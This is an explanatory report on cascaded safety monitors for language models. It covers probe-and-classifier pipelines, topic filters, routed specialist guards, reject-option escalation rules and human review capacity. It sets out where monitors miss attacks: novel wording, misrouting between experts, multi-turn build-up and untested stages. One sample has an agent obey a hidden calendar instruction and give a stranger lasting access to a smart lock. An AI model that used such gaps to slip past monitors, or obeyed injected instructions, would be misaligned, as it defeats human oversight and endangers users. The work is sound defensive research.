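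The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from the updated second-stage classifier, which by itself used three times less compute. Adding the first stage reduced compute by a further factor of about 1.8, while the simple formula would predict 2.3.

Over-flagging at the first stage also means the second needs a lower FPR to keep false alarms down. In the imagined service, suppose a lower threshold raises the specialist's recall from 90% to 98% and its FPR from 1% to 10%. With the same judge, the cascade catches 176 harmful conversations instead of 162, but false alarms rise from 200 to 2,000 and precision falls to 8%. To bring false alarms back to 200, the judge would need an FPR of 0.2% instead of 2%. Anthropic's researchers made their second stage similarly strict, setting it to flag only 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of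 chatbot conversations, when run by itself.

### A probe as the first stage

The final system replaces the light classifier with a linear probe on the activations of the model it protects, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe adds almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives $C \approx 0.055$, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43, which matches the reported saving.

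| System | Compute (oldest = 100) | Live traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final system used about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. During December 2025 the researchers ran it on live traffic without letting it act, and it would have refused 0.05% of exchanges. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for its original classifiers in early 2025, but the final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. In a service with a million exchanges a day, it would send about 55,000 to the second stage and refuse about 500. Some of those 500 would be real attacks,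 so the refusal rate isn't quite a false positive rate.

The evidence on compute use is much firmer than the evidence on robustness. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Red-teamers found only one in 198,000 queries to the final system, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.03 per thousand queries, a range that includes the measured rates of all three other systems. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments to red-teamers between systems. It is fair to conclude that the large saving in compute didn't cause any obvious loss of protection, but the vulnerability counts aren't enough to rank the four systems.

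Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that works on all eight questions, in about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system. Nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme had found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside it found some with a lot of effort and automated tools.

The final system also combines its two stages differently. When the probe escalates an exchange, the classifier doesn't simply overrule it. The system takes a weighted average of their logits, which are scores before the sigmoid:

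$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system refuses when $z_{\text{final}}$ is above 0. If the probe gives +6 and the classifier gives −2, the weighted average is +2.4 and the system refuses, although the classifier alone would have let the exchange through. If the probe gives only +1 and the classifier −3, the average is −0.8 and the exchange continues. A strong first-stage score can therefore outweigh a mistaken clearance by the second stage, which is one way a strict cascade misses harmful exchanges. The Gemini cascade also protects strong first-stage signals, because it uses the probe's score alone when that score is very high.

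Averaging logits is closely related to multiplying likelihood ratios, because a logit is the logarithm of the odds, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. But averaging logits uses each monitor's degree of confidence, not just its yes or no.

The researchers also tested whether the probe and the classifier differ. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, the Haiku-based classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's scores than with those of the smaller text classifier. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku-based classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers, even though the probe needs far less compute. The researchers chose the weights for averaging using the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

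This supports the advice to combine different types of evidence. But the correlations come from attempted attacks, so they give little evidence of how many false alarms the two monitors share. Both monitors also learned from the same kind of synthetic data, based on the same list of prohibited subjects. If that data left out a type of harm, reading activations instead of text would not necessarily help detect it.

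### Filtering by topic first

OpenAI's first stage for biological and chemical risks starts with an easier question. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system with two tiers, which the company also uses for cybersecurity:

1. A fast classifier decides whether a message concerns one of the covered subjects, regardless of whether it is harmful.
2. If so, a language model trained for safety reasoning works out where the response falls in a taxonomy of threats, and blocks it if the taxonomy counts it as high risk.

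The second tier resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, the slow policy-reading model from the first section, so running it on every message would be expensive. It also makes mistakes. OpenAI measured F1 scores of 82.8% and 81.3% for its internal safety reasoner on two public moderation datasets, though these tests covered general moderation, not biology.

A topic filter passes on far more harmless traffic than a filter for harm would. If 2% of the imagined service's conversations were about biology or security, the reasoner would read about 20,000 a day, mostly from students and professionals. But the two tiers should share fewer false alarms. The first tier flags a student's question about viruses for its topic, which gives the second tier no particular reason to classify it as dangerous. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempted jailbreaks directly, so its second stage is more likely to repeat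 the first stage's false alarms.

The risk is that the filter misses a dangerous request that doesn't read like biology, so the request never reaches the reasoner. OpenAI reduces this risk by running more than one topic classifier, including some that read activations, and escalating a message if any of them flags it. The worked example above has the same arrangement, with parallel monitors at the first stage and a stricter one behind them.

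Higher-risk uses also have a separate set of activation classifiers that detect signs that the model is about to produce something harmful. When one of them fires, the system pauses the response while another check decides whether the content is harmful. The system then blocks the response or lets it continue.

OpenAI trains the model's own refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Refusals and monitors work in parallel, since either can stop a harmful answer. In a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 95.3% of the benign ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and answered 99%. These figures cover refusals and monitors together, and an answer that got through was not necessarily dangerous.

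SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a later test of the model with and without its biology classifiers. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening. Versions with the full production safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all the requests even without the classifiers.

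The monitors successfully covered a gap in the model's training, but they also hid it. Someone who tested only the complete product would have seen perfect refusals and concluded that two layers were working when only one was. A developer has to switch layers off one at a time to find this kind of weakness.

### Routing each input to a specialist

The designs so far use one or two broad monitors. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, argue that a single guard model has to learn too many different boundaries at once. An agent that deletes someone's emails without permission is unsafe, for example, but not in the way that hate speech is. Their system, RouteGuard, divides the work among five small experts:

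- agent safety;
- cyberattacks, copyright violations and sensitive information;
- physical harm, including self-harm and abuse;
- non-violent misconduct;
- social risks, such as hate speech and misinformation.

A router first reads each conversation and selects the experts that should check it. It can select several, or none if the conversation looks safe (the "null route"). Each selected expert lists the violations it finds in its own domain, and the system combines the lists. If no expert finds a violation, the verdict is "safe".

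Each expert is a version of Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, while the router has up to 8 billion. The researchers trained and tested the system on GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 samples that they drew from nine existing datasets and relabelled with 15 categories of harm. They kept two of the nine sources out of training to test the system on unfamiliar data. In the table, category F1 measures how well a system identifies the specific violations in unsafe samples.

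| System | Familiar sources: unsafe F1 | Category F1 | New sources: unsafe F1 | Category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 91.5 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 53.0 |
| Single Qwen3Guard 8B, retrained | 91.3 | 71.8 | 36.9 | 23.1 |
| Single Llama Guard 3 8B, retrained | 90.5 | 70.4 | 66.1 | 46.4 |
| Same five experts, nearest-neighbour router | 71.5 | 55.4 | 29.5 | 19.3 |

On familiar sources, routing gains almost nothing over one retrained model of about the same size. On new sources, it does far better than the single Qwen3Guard. But Llama Guard 3 separates safe from unsafe content just as well, so a developer might gain as much by choosing a different base model. RouteGuard's clearest advantage is in naming the type of harm, where it scores 6.6 points higher than Llama Guard 3.

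The last row of the table, perhaps the most useful, pairs the same experts with a simple router that looks up the most similar training examples. Unsafe F1 on familiar sources drops by 20 points, so good specialists are of little use if the router sends inputs to the wrong ones.

Specialisation helps much more in some domains than in others. The small agent-safety expert had an F1 score of 94.4 in its domain, against 83.1 for a single 8-billion-parameter model. For social risks, the expert scored 70.7 and the large model 74.2. Records of agents using tools look very different from ordinary chats, which may partly explain why a small model can learn that domain so well.

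The labels also warrant some caution. Mo and colleagues call the benchmark human-annotated, but people decided the labels only for the 12,327 samples on which three language models disagreed. For the other 62%, the models' unanimous vote became the label. If all three models shared a blind spot, monitors with the same blind spot would score higher.

Routing lets a developer add a new expert without retraining the old ones. Mo and colleagues introduced the five domains one after another and retrained only the router each time, on a 20% sample of data from all domains so far. Single models trained on each new domain in turn got worse at naming violations. The comparison gave RouteGuard an advantage, because the single models weren't trained on the same sample of data from earlier domains. The experiment still shows that adding an expert is workable, which matters when a developer quickly needs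 a monitor for a new type of harm.

### Cases that fall between two experts

Routing can make a system miss violations in a way that an ordinary cascade doesn't. An email that impersonates a bank to collect passwords could count as a cyberattack or as non-violent misconduct, which RouteGuard assigns to different experts. Mo and colleagues trained each expert to answer "none" when a violation belongs entirely to another domain. If the correct label is "cyberattack" but the router chooses only the misconduct expert, that expert answers "none", as it was trained to, and the system labels the email safe.

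None of the components' own tests would necessarily reveal this. The cyber expert may catch such emails reliably when it receives them, and the misconduct expert is right to leave them alone. In the imagined service, suppose the router sends 10% of the harmful conversations down the null route and 10% of the rest only to the wrong experts, while the right expert catches 95% of what it receives:

$$0.90 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 = 77\%$$

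The pipeline catches 154 of the 200 harmful conversations, although each expert has a recall of 95% in its own domain.

Harms often overlap. In GuardZoo, 35% of the unsafe samples involve more than one category. In one of them, an agent reads a calendar entry containing a hidden instruction and gives a stranger permanent access to a smart lock. The sample is labeled as agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent misconduct, so three experts could flag it. This overlap makes a complete miss less likely, but the system may still record only part of the problem, and the case might then go to a reviewer who handles agent errors when it needed someone from security. The email is more dangerous for the pipeline because it has only one correct label and resembles something else.

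One remedy is to skip the router and run every expert on every input. RouteGuard's five experts have 3 billion parameters in total, fewer than its 4-billion-parameter router. But the experts would then run in parallel, and their false alarms would add up. Five experts with independent 1% FPRs would together flag 4.9% of harmless conversations. The router reduces false alarms because the system flags a conversation only when both the router and an expert flag it.

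Another remedy takes fewer resources because it uses information the system already has. When the router sends a conversation to an expert and the expert returns "none", their outputs conflict about whether anything is wrong. RouteGuard treats the result as safe, but a developer could log it as unresolved and pass it to a generalist, which isn't limited to one domain. That would catch some of the misrouted emails. It would not help with conversations on the null route, where no expert runs and the only record is the router's classification of the conversation as safe.

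## Rules for passing a case from one monitor to the next

After scoring a case, a monitor can let it pass, block it or escalate it. The standard rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. C. K. Chow worked out the best such rule for pattern recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The rule lets a classifier decline to classify an input, which researchers call the reject option. In a cascade, declined cases go to the next monitor or to a person.

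### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a case is harmful, and assume for now that a review always gives the right answer. Passing a harmful case costs $M$, blocking a harmless one costs $B$, and a review costs $R$ either way. The expected costs are then $pM$ for passing, $(1-p)B$ for blocking and $R$ for escalating. Escalation is cheapest when $R$ is below both of the others:

$$R < pM \ \text{ and } \ R < (1-p)B, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{R}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{R}{B}$$

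If a review carries a loss of 1, a miss 1,000 and a wrongful block 10, the monitor should escalate any case whose probability $p$ of being harmful is between 0.001 and 0.9. At $p = 0.05$, for example, the expected loss is 50 for passing the case, 9.5 for blocking it and 1 for sending it to review.

Without review, the policy with the lowest expected loss would be to block everything above $p = B/(M+B)$, which is about 0.01. In the imagined service, 1.8% of the specialist's flags are correct, so the service would block all 10,178 flagged conversations a day, with a loss of 99,980 from wrongful blocks. Reviewing them all would instead incur a loss of 10,178. Once the loss per review reaches about 9.9, the escalation band disappears and no case is worth reviewing. A backlog also raises the effective loss per review, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies escalation to experts with backlogs.

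The rule doesn't need a precise $p$ for every case. In the version in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), both kinds of error cost 1 and a rejection costs $c$, so the classifier rejects when $p$ is between $c$ and $1-c$. With $c = 0.2$, a $p$ of 0.88 and a $p$ of 0.96 lead to the same decision, because both are above 0.8.

Errors in probability estimates matter when they move a case across a limit. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that inaccurate probabilities worsen the trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A developer with labelled data can similarly tune the two limits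 directly instead of calculating them from costs.

The most common error comes from ignoring the difference in base rates between the test set and live traffic. In the imagined service, a score of 0.95 from a specialist calibrated on a test set that is 80% harmful corresponds to a live probability of only about 0.001, assuming that harmful and harmless conversations each look the same in the test set as in live traffic. A developer who applied the limits of 0.001 and 0.9 to the raw scores would escalate nearly everything and block some conversations that have only a 0.05% chance of being harmful.

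### When the next monitor also makes mistakes

The earlier range assumes that reviews are always right. If the next stage instead misses 10% of the harmful cases it receives, escalating costs $R + 0.1\,pM$, and the band narrows from 0.001–0.9 to 0.0011–0.08.

The upper limit falls so far because the loss from a miss is so large. Escalating a case that is certainly harmful now has an expected loss of 101, because the next stage has a one-in-ten chance of clearing it. At $p = 0.5$, the expected loss is 51 for escalating and 5 for blocking. When a miss does this much harm, a developer shouldn't let a fallible judge clear a case to which the first monitor gave a high score. The weighted average in Constitutional Classifiers++ gives some protection against that.

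Later work accounts for the next stage's mistakes case by case. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced "learning to defer", which includes the human expert's decisions in the loss that training minimises. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier together with a "rejector", which chooses whether the classifier or the expert decides. Such a system could escalate a question about fraud but keep a chemistry question with the same score if the expert is weak in chemistry.

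Developers can sometimes rely on the first model's confidence alone to decide which cases to escalate. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that this rule is optimal if the second model is equally likely to be wrong on every input. The rule can fail if the second model is a specialist that does well only on some inputs, because the first model then escalates cases that the second handles worse. This may have happened in Google DeepMind's cascade. Noisy labels and a shift between training data and live data can also make the rule fail.

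### Harmful cases below the band

Suppose a monitor gives a harmful request of an unfamiliar kind a score of 0.0005. Under the cost rule, passing it costs 0.5 on average and reviewing it costs 1, so the monitor passes it. If three in ten requests like this one are harmful, the monitor has applied the rule correctly to a wrong probability, and passing the request costs 300 on average.

Lowering the limit is a poor remedy. A limit of 0.0004 would catch this request, but the next one might score 0.00001. The average conversation in the imagined service has a probability of 0.0002, so a limit low enough to catch both requests would send much of the ordinary traffic to the judge.

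Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how often a low-compute classifier makes this kind of mistake in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*. Their pipeline, GuardChain, has three stages: a pattern matcher; a classifier that counts words and letter sequences and runs on an ordinary processor; and Mamba-130M, a small neural network that runs on a graphics processor. They trained the classifier on four collections of jailbreaks and tested it on five others, which contained 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts.

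The classifier labelled 2,307 of the attacks (72%) harmless. Words that never appeared in its training data had almost no influence on the score, so it had little basis for flagging an attack written in new vocabulary. GuardChain sent 20% of the prompts to Mamba, the last stage, which caught 397 of these attacks. The other 1,910 (60% of all the attacks) passed. Majhi and colleagues say the classifier was confident enough about all 2,307 to skip the last stage, but that can't be right, since Mamba received and caught 397 of them.

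When Mamba read every prompt, it missed only about 80 attacks, but it flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, compared with 7 for the pipeline. Its F1 score of 0.981 therefore overstates how well it works. Its training may also have helped its results. The same Mamba model was used in the tests on familiar and unfamiliar prompts, and two larger networks scored about as well on the unfamiliar ones only after training on data that included those five collections.

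### A fixed margin around the threshold

GuardChain escalates a prompt if the classifier's score is within 0.15 of the decision boundary, a margin that isn't calculated from costs. With a boundary of 0.5, it escalates scores between 0.35 and 0.65, which is equivalent to Chow's rule with $c = 0.35$. This treats a review as about a third as bad as an error, and a miss as equally bad as a wrongful block. Few developers would choose those values for jailbreaks if they had to state them openly.

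Widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 changed the F1 score by no more than 0.002 on familiar prompts, but raised it from 0.478 to 0.573 on unfamiliar ones. A developer who chose the margin using familiar prompts would therefore see no reason to widen it.

When Majhi and colleagues used the pipeline to detect toxic comments, the margin caused it to escalate 99.5% of the samples. Only 8% of the comments were toxic, and the classifier worked best with a threshold of 0.15. A margin of 0.15 around that threshold covers every score from 0 to 0.30, so the classifier could never clear a comment by itself.

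The formula in the paper's main text centres the band on 0.5 regardless of the threshold, which would cause the opposite problem. A comment scoring 0.25 is toxic by the classifier's own threshold, but it would pass without escalation because its score is below the band's lower edge of 0.35. Majhi and colleagues recommend setting the margin separately for each task, and suggest 0.05 for a threshold of 0.15.

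A small model was also trained to decide which prompts to escalate. On familiar data, it escalated only 1.1% of prompts and did slightly better than a fixed margin. On prompts with distorted spelling, it did worse than the fixed margin and even worse than the classifier alone. Its training on familiar prompts had not taught it when to trust the classifier on distorted ones.

Stages that never escalate their verdicts can also hurt a pipeline's performance. On familiar prompts, the classifier alone had an F1 score of 0.968. When the pattern matcher ran first and settled 18% of the prompts by itself, the score fell to 0.909, presumably because no later stage could correct the matcher's mistakes.

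### Triggers that ignore the first monitor's confidence

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject an input. In ambiguity rejection, the input lies where the classes overlap or where the model can't represent the boundary between them. In novelty rejection, the input is too different from the training data. Chow's band handles ambiguity, but novel inputs need a separate check because they can score anywhere.

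A check that is separate from the monitor can work with any monitor, and a developer can add it without retraining anything. The log also shows clearly why a case was passed to the next monitor. But Hendrickx and colleagues note that the check can't learn from the monitor's mistakes, because the two share no information.

**Unfamiliar input.** The simplest novelty trigger for a classifier like GuardChain's would count the words in a prompt that are missing from the classifier's training data. Other triggers measure the distance between an input and the nearest training examples. These triggers are suited to detecting new languages, new file formats and unusually long or short prompts.

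Most unusual inputs are harmless, so escalating them mainly gives the judge more to read. The specialist in the first section missed 32 unfamiliar harmful conversations a day. Suppose a trigger sends the judge the most unusual 1% of traffic, about 10,000 conversations a day, and these include 16 of the 32. With 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, the judge would find about 14 of them and raise about 200 false alarms. A random 1% of traffic would contain about 0.3 of the 32 on average.

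A novelty trigger misses harmful actions that look ordinary. In *AgentTrust*, Yang tried to judge an agent's action by finding the most similar earlier action and reusing its verdict. This was right only about 58% of the time, close to guessing, because an agent can use the same command to read a password whether it is fixing a fault or stealing the password. A trigger that measures distance from earlier actions would not flag the theft as new either.

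**Disagreement between monitors.** If two monitors read the same case and only one flags it, at least one of them is wrong. In one of Yang's experiments, two Claude models judged actions whose danger depended on intent. They agreed on 62% of the actions, and 97% of those shared verdicts were correct, compared with 70% of one model's verdicts overall. If the figures describe the same set of actions, about 28 of every 30 errors that model made were on the 38% where the two disagreed.

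Using disagreement between monitors as a trigger requires running a second monitor on traffic that the first would have passed, which a cascade is designed to avoid. The obvious choice for the second monitor is another cheap specialist. Developers also have to decide what happens when the monitors disagree. An earlier version of AgentTrust took the more severe of two verdicts, one from a set of rules and one from a judge, and its false-positive rate rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. Escalating those cases instead would have added reviews but no wrongful blocks.

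Disagreement between monitors can't reveal a case that both miss. Majhi and colleagues found that 23% of the errors made by Mamba and one of their word-counting classifiers overlapped on familiar prompts. They describe the two as failing on different inputs, but independent errors would have overlapped by at most about 4%.

**Severity.** A more serious harm has a higher $M$, which lowers the bottom of the band. If $M$ for a missed request for help with a biological weapon is 100,000 instead of 1,000, the bottom falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, which is one-twentieth of the average probability in the imagined service. The judge should then read nearly every conversation on the subject, which is roughly how OpenAI's topic filter for biology works.

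Like that filter, the trigger escalates many harmless conversations and works only if some monitor identifies the subject. The developer must also have rated the subject as high-stakes beforehand, so the trigger doesn't cover new kinds of severe harm that haven't been rated.

**Irreversibility.** When an agent is about to delete a database, send money or make a private file public, a correct verdict an hour later may be too late to prevent the harm. AgentTrust has four verdicts for an action: allow, warn, review and block. "Warn" lets the action run, while "review" pauses it until a person or a stronger check decides. A developer can require this pause for a list of irreversible actions, whatever score the monitor gives them.

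Every pause delays legitimate work, so the list has to be short, and it will also have gaps. A list of destructive commands would probably omit reading a password, because that changes nothing on the system, but nobody can undo the leak. An agent can also do lasting harm through a series of steps that are each reversible.

Weak signals can add up over the history of a session or an account. For example, ten messages might each be twice as likely to appear in a harmful conversation as in a harmless one. Judged alone, each has about a 0.04% probability of coming from a harmful conversation, so it passes. If the signals are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise the probability to 17%. Three such messages would be enough to reach the band.

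Majhi and colleagues tested their classifiers on 500 conversations that worked up to a harmful request over five turns. One classifier flagged every conversation, typically by the second turn. Another flagged 96%, but in 71% of the conversations it flagged nothing until the fifth turn, which contained the harmful request. The conversations came from templates, which probably made them easier to catch. The results also don't include harmless conversations of the same form, so a classifier may flag early turns only because of their academic phrasing.

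A history trigger requires the developer to store and link records, and it burdens people whose work looks suspicious, such as security researchers. It doesn't help with a new account or with an attacker who uses many accounts. If the history consists only of the first monitor's scores, the trigger also misses what that monitor misses, because combining ten very low scores produces an even lower one. Refusals, earlier confirmed violations and attempts to obtain more access are better evidence.

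Each trigger adds to the judge's workload, and a harmful case can still avoid all five, which leaves it to random audits.

### A confidence gate and unfamiliar actions

Yang's study also shows that the right rule for passing on a case depends on the kinds of actions being monitored. AgentTrust first checks an agent's action against 170 hand-written rules, such as a rule against deleting a whole file system. Yang compared these rules with language-model judges on 630 actions of familiar kinds and 189 from a collection built independently of the rules. In the table, a miss is a dangerous action that the system allowed or only warned about, and a false alarm is a harmless action that received any verdict other than "allow".

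| Monitor alone | Familiar: accuracy | Misses | False alarms | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 95.4% | 6.1% | 2.1% | 48.1% | 52.9% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 9.9% | 1.6% | 85.2% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.7% | 7.8% | 1.1% | 84.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 1.7% | 19.7% | 83.6% | 1.1% | 6.9% |

The rules were the most accurate monitor on familiar actions and by far the least accurate on unfamiliar ones. A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 76% on the unfamiliar set. Yang then wrote more rules for cloud systems, which raised the rules' accuracy there from 48% to 56%, but three of the eight categories, including databases, did not improve. The sample of 189 actions is too small to rank the three best judges, but the gap between the judges and the rules is far too large to be chance.

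Yang combined the rules and the judge with a confidence gate. The judge can make the rules' verdict more severe only if its stated confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the rules' verdict stands. With Sonnet as the judge, the combined system reached 98.3% accuracy on familiar actions. Misses fell from 6.1% to 0.9%, and false alarms stayed at 2.1%.

Yang had to set the gate by hand for each provider. GPT-5.5 raised false alarms on a fifth of the harmless familiar actions, so it needed a stricter threshold than the Claude models. A stated confidence of 90% evidently means different things from different models, so a developer who replaces the judge without resetting the gate unintentionally changes the escalation rule.

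On unfamiliar actions, the gated combination was only about 78% accurate, worse than the best judge alone. The judge could raise the severity rating but not lower it, so the rules' many false alarms remained. Yang proposes giving priority to the rules on familiar traffic and to the judge on unfamiliar traffic. In the experiments, the familiar and unfamiliar datasets were known in advance. A live service would need a novelty trigger to tell the two kinds of traffic apart, and that trigger would have the weaknesses described above.

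The gate also lets an action proceed when the judge suspects harm but falls short of the threshold, just as if the judge had seen nothing wrong. Under the cost rule, by contrast, a suspicion of serious harm is a reason to escalate even when the judge is uncertain.

### A guarantee on missed attacks

Many commercial judges return only a verdict, so a developer has no score on which to set a band. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, adjust the judge's prompt instead. The developer chooses the highest acceptable missed-attack rate, $\alpha$. The method then looks for a prompt that passes as many harmless cases as possible while staying below that limit. The simpler of their two procedures works as follows:

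1. A program writes 20 candidate prompts, using training data only.
2. The judge runs each prompt on a separate set of labelled cases, the certification set.
3. For each prompt, the researchers calculate the highest missed-attack rate that is still plausible given the number of attacks it missed.
4. They discard every prompt for which this upper bound exceeds $\alpha$, and keep the one that passes the most harmless cases.

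If a prompt misses $k$ of $m$ attacks, its upper bound $u$ is the rate at which so few misses would be very unlucky:

$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(m, u) \le k\big) = \frac{\delta}{20}$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, which the researchers set at 10%. They divide it by 20 because they test 20 prompts, and each bad one has its own chance of looking good by luck.

The bound is much stricter when the certification set is small. With 903 attacks in the set and a limit of 10%, a prompt may miss at most 67, or 7.4%. With 149 attacks, it may miss only 5, or 3.4%. In four of the twelve tests on prompt injection, none of the 20 prompts qualified. The second procedure, CRISP, rewrites prompts in response to their results and limits how much each test reveals about the certification set, to prevent the search from overfitting to it. CRISP found a qualifying prompt in all twelve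 tests.

These are CRISP's results on new test data, with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge:

| Limit on missed attacks | Hidden injections: missed | Harmless blocked | Direct injections: missed | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no limit | 38% | 7% | 35% | 3% |
| 30% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 0% |
| 20% | 14% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 1% | 22% | 4% | 6% |

The missed-attack rate stayed below the limit every time. Jawad and colleagues also repeated the experiment on 50 random divisions of the data with another judge. At a limit of 20%, CRISP found a prompt in 49 of them, and the missed-attack rate stayed below the limit in all 49, averaging 9%. The guarantee only requires success 90% of the time, so the method is cautious, and this caution causes more harmless conversations to be blocked. A judge that blocked 22% of the harmless conversations escalated by the imagined service's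 specialist would raise about 2,200 false alarms a day.

The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the certification set. A change in the base rate doesn't affect it, since it concerns only the share of attacks missed, but a change in the mix of attacks can. Suppose a judge misses 10% of familiar attacks, and then a fifth of attacks are replaced by a new kind that it misses 80% of the time. Its overall missed-attack rate is now 24%, while the certified rate is still 10%. Jawad and colleagues write that a change in attacks, users or the judge model can invalidate the guarantee.

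It also does not cover attackers who keep trying. The researchers gave an attacker up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks. The prompt certified at 10% let through at most 7% of the attacks, while a prompt optimised only for average performance let through 80%. This is encouraging, but 7% of 30 is about two attacks, and the variants came from a fixed list.

In a cascade, the certificate covers only the stage that the developer tested. If the specialist misses 10% of attacks and the judge is certified to miss at most 10% of those it receives, the pipeline could miss 19%. To bound the whole pipeline's miss rate, a developer would have to run the certification set through every stage and include the kinds of attacks that the specialist scores low.

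### A specification for one hand-off

If nobody writes down the escalation rule, the software's defaults determine which cases are passed on. In Jawad and colleagues' experiments, any reply from the judge that the software couldn't read counted as ALLOW. Their measured rates include these replies, so the results are fair, but in a live service the same default would let everything through whenever the judge broke down.

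The specification below covers how the specialist passes a case to the judge in the imagined service, for agents that can act through tools. Its main limits are based on the costs used above and a judge that misses 10% of harmful cases. The time limits are illustrative.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The probability of harm, rescaled to the live base rate, is between 0.001 and 0.08 (the specialist blocks anything higher). For weapons subjects the lower limit is 0.00001. The specialist also escalates the most unusual 1% of inputs, any case that only a second specialist flags, any action on the irreversible list, and any account whose combined signals over 30 days exceed 0.001. |
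| Evidence passed on | The judge receives the full transcript, the proposed action and the relevant policy. The log records the trigger and the specialist's score, but the judge doesn't see the score, so that it is less likely to repeat the specialist's error. |
| Time limit | 10 seconds for an irreversible action, 10 minutes for anything else. |
| Default if nobody answers | An irreversible action stays paused and goes to the reviewer on duty. Other work continues, and the case joins the queue for later review. A missing or unreadable verdict never counts as clearance. |
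| Owner | One named engineer on the monitoring team, who approves and records every change to a limit, a prompt or the irreversible list. |
| Recalibration | 1 March 2027, or immediately after a change to the watched model, the specialist, the judge, its prompt or the agents' tools. |

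## Human review as the last stage

In the imagined service, the specialist and the judge send reviewers 362 conversations a day, of which 162 are harmful. Ten minutes for each is more realistic than the five allowed in earlier sections if the reviewer has to read a long conversation, look at the account's history and write down a reason. At that rate, each day's queue takes about 60 hours to review, which is full-time work for seven or eight people.

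### How capacity sets the thresholds

Suppose the service has only three reviewers, who can read 144 cases a day between them. If they take cases in random order, they find about 64 harmful conversations. Recall for the whole pipeline is then 32%, although the two monitors together have a recall of 81%.

Ranking the queue by the judge's score helps. If the 144 highest-scoring cases include 108 harmful ones, recall is 54%. Raising the judge's threshold until it flags only those 144 cases would catch the same 108, but a ranked queue also keeps the other 218 cases on record as flagged and unread, so someone can go back to them after an incident.

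Reviewer capacity also limits how low the specialist's threshold can be set. In an earlier example, lowering it let the cascade catch 14 more harmful conversations a day but raised daily false alarms from 200 to 2,000. At ten minutes a case, reviewers would need about 300 more hours a day, or about 22 hours for each additional harmful conversation. Most developers would not hire that many people, so they would keep the threshold high and leave those 14 conversations unflagged.

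In practice, monitors can flag far more transcripts than people review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, compiles figures that Anthropic has published about its internal agents. Monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50. Spending ten minutes on each flagged transcript would require more than 400 full-time reviewers. OpenAI's published figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding sessions went on to further review.

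According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), a second automated stage at Anthropic filters out false positives and passes the remaining 50 or so cases a week to researchers in AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are misaligned. The filter forwards about one flag in 2,000. If 0.1% of the flags were real problems, there would be 100 a week, twice as many as people review. The number of problems the pipeline catches therefore depends at least as much on the filter as on the reviewers.

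### From a flag to a decision

A reviewer can read a short chat in full, but not the transcript of a long agent run. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Semafor reports that three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face breach and found about 1,300 transcripts, many with millions of tokens. Working eight hours a day, the three together could have read about three transcripts of a million tokens each in full. So reviewers of agents have to rely on summaries, search and the monitor's stated reason. At Anthropic, a model summarises cases before a person reviews them.

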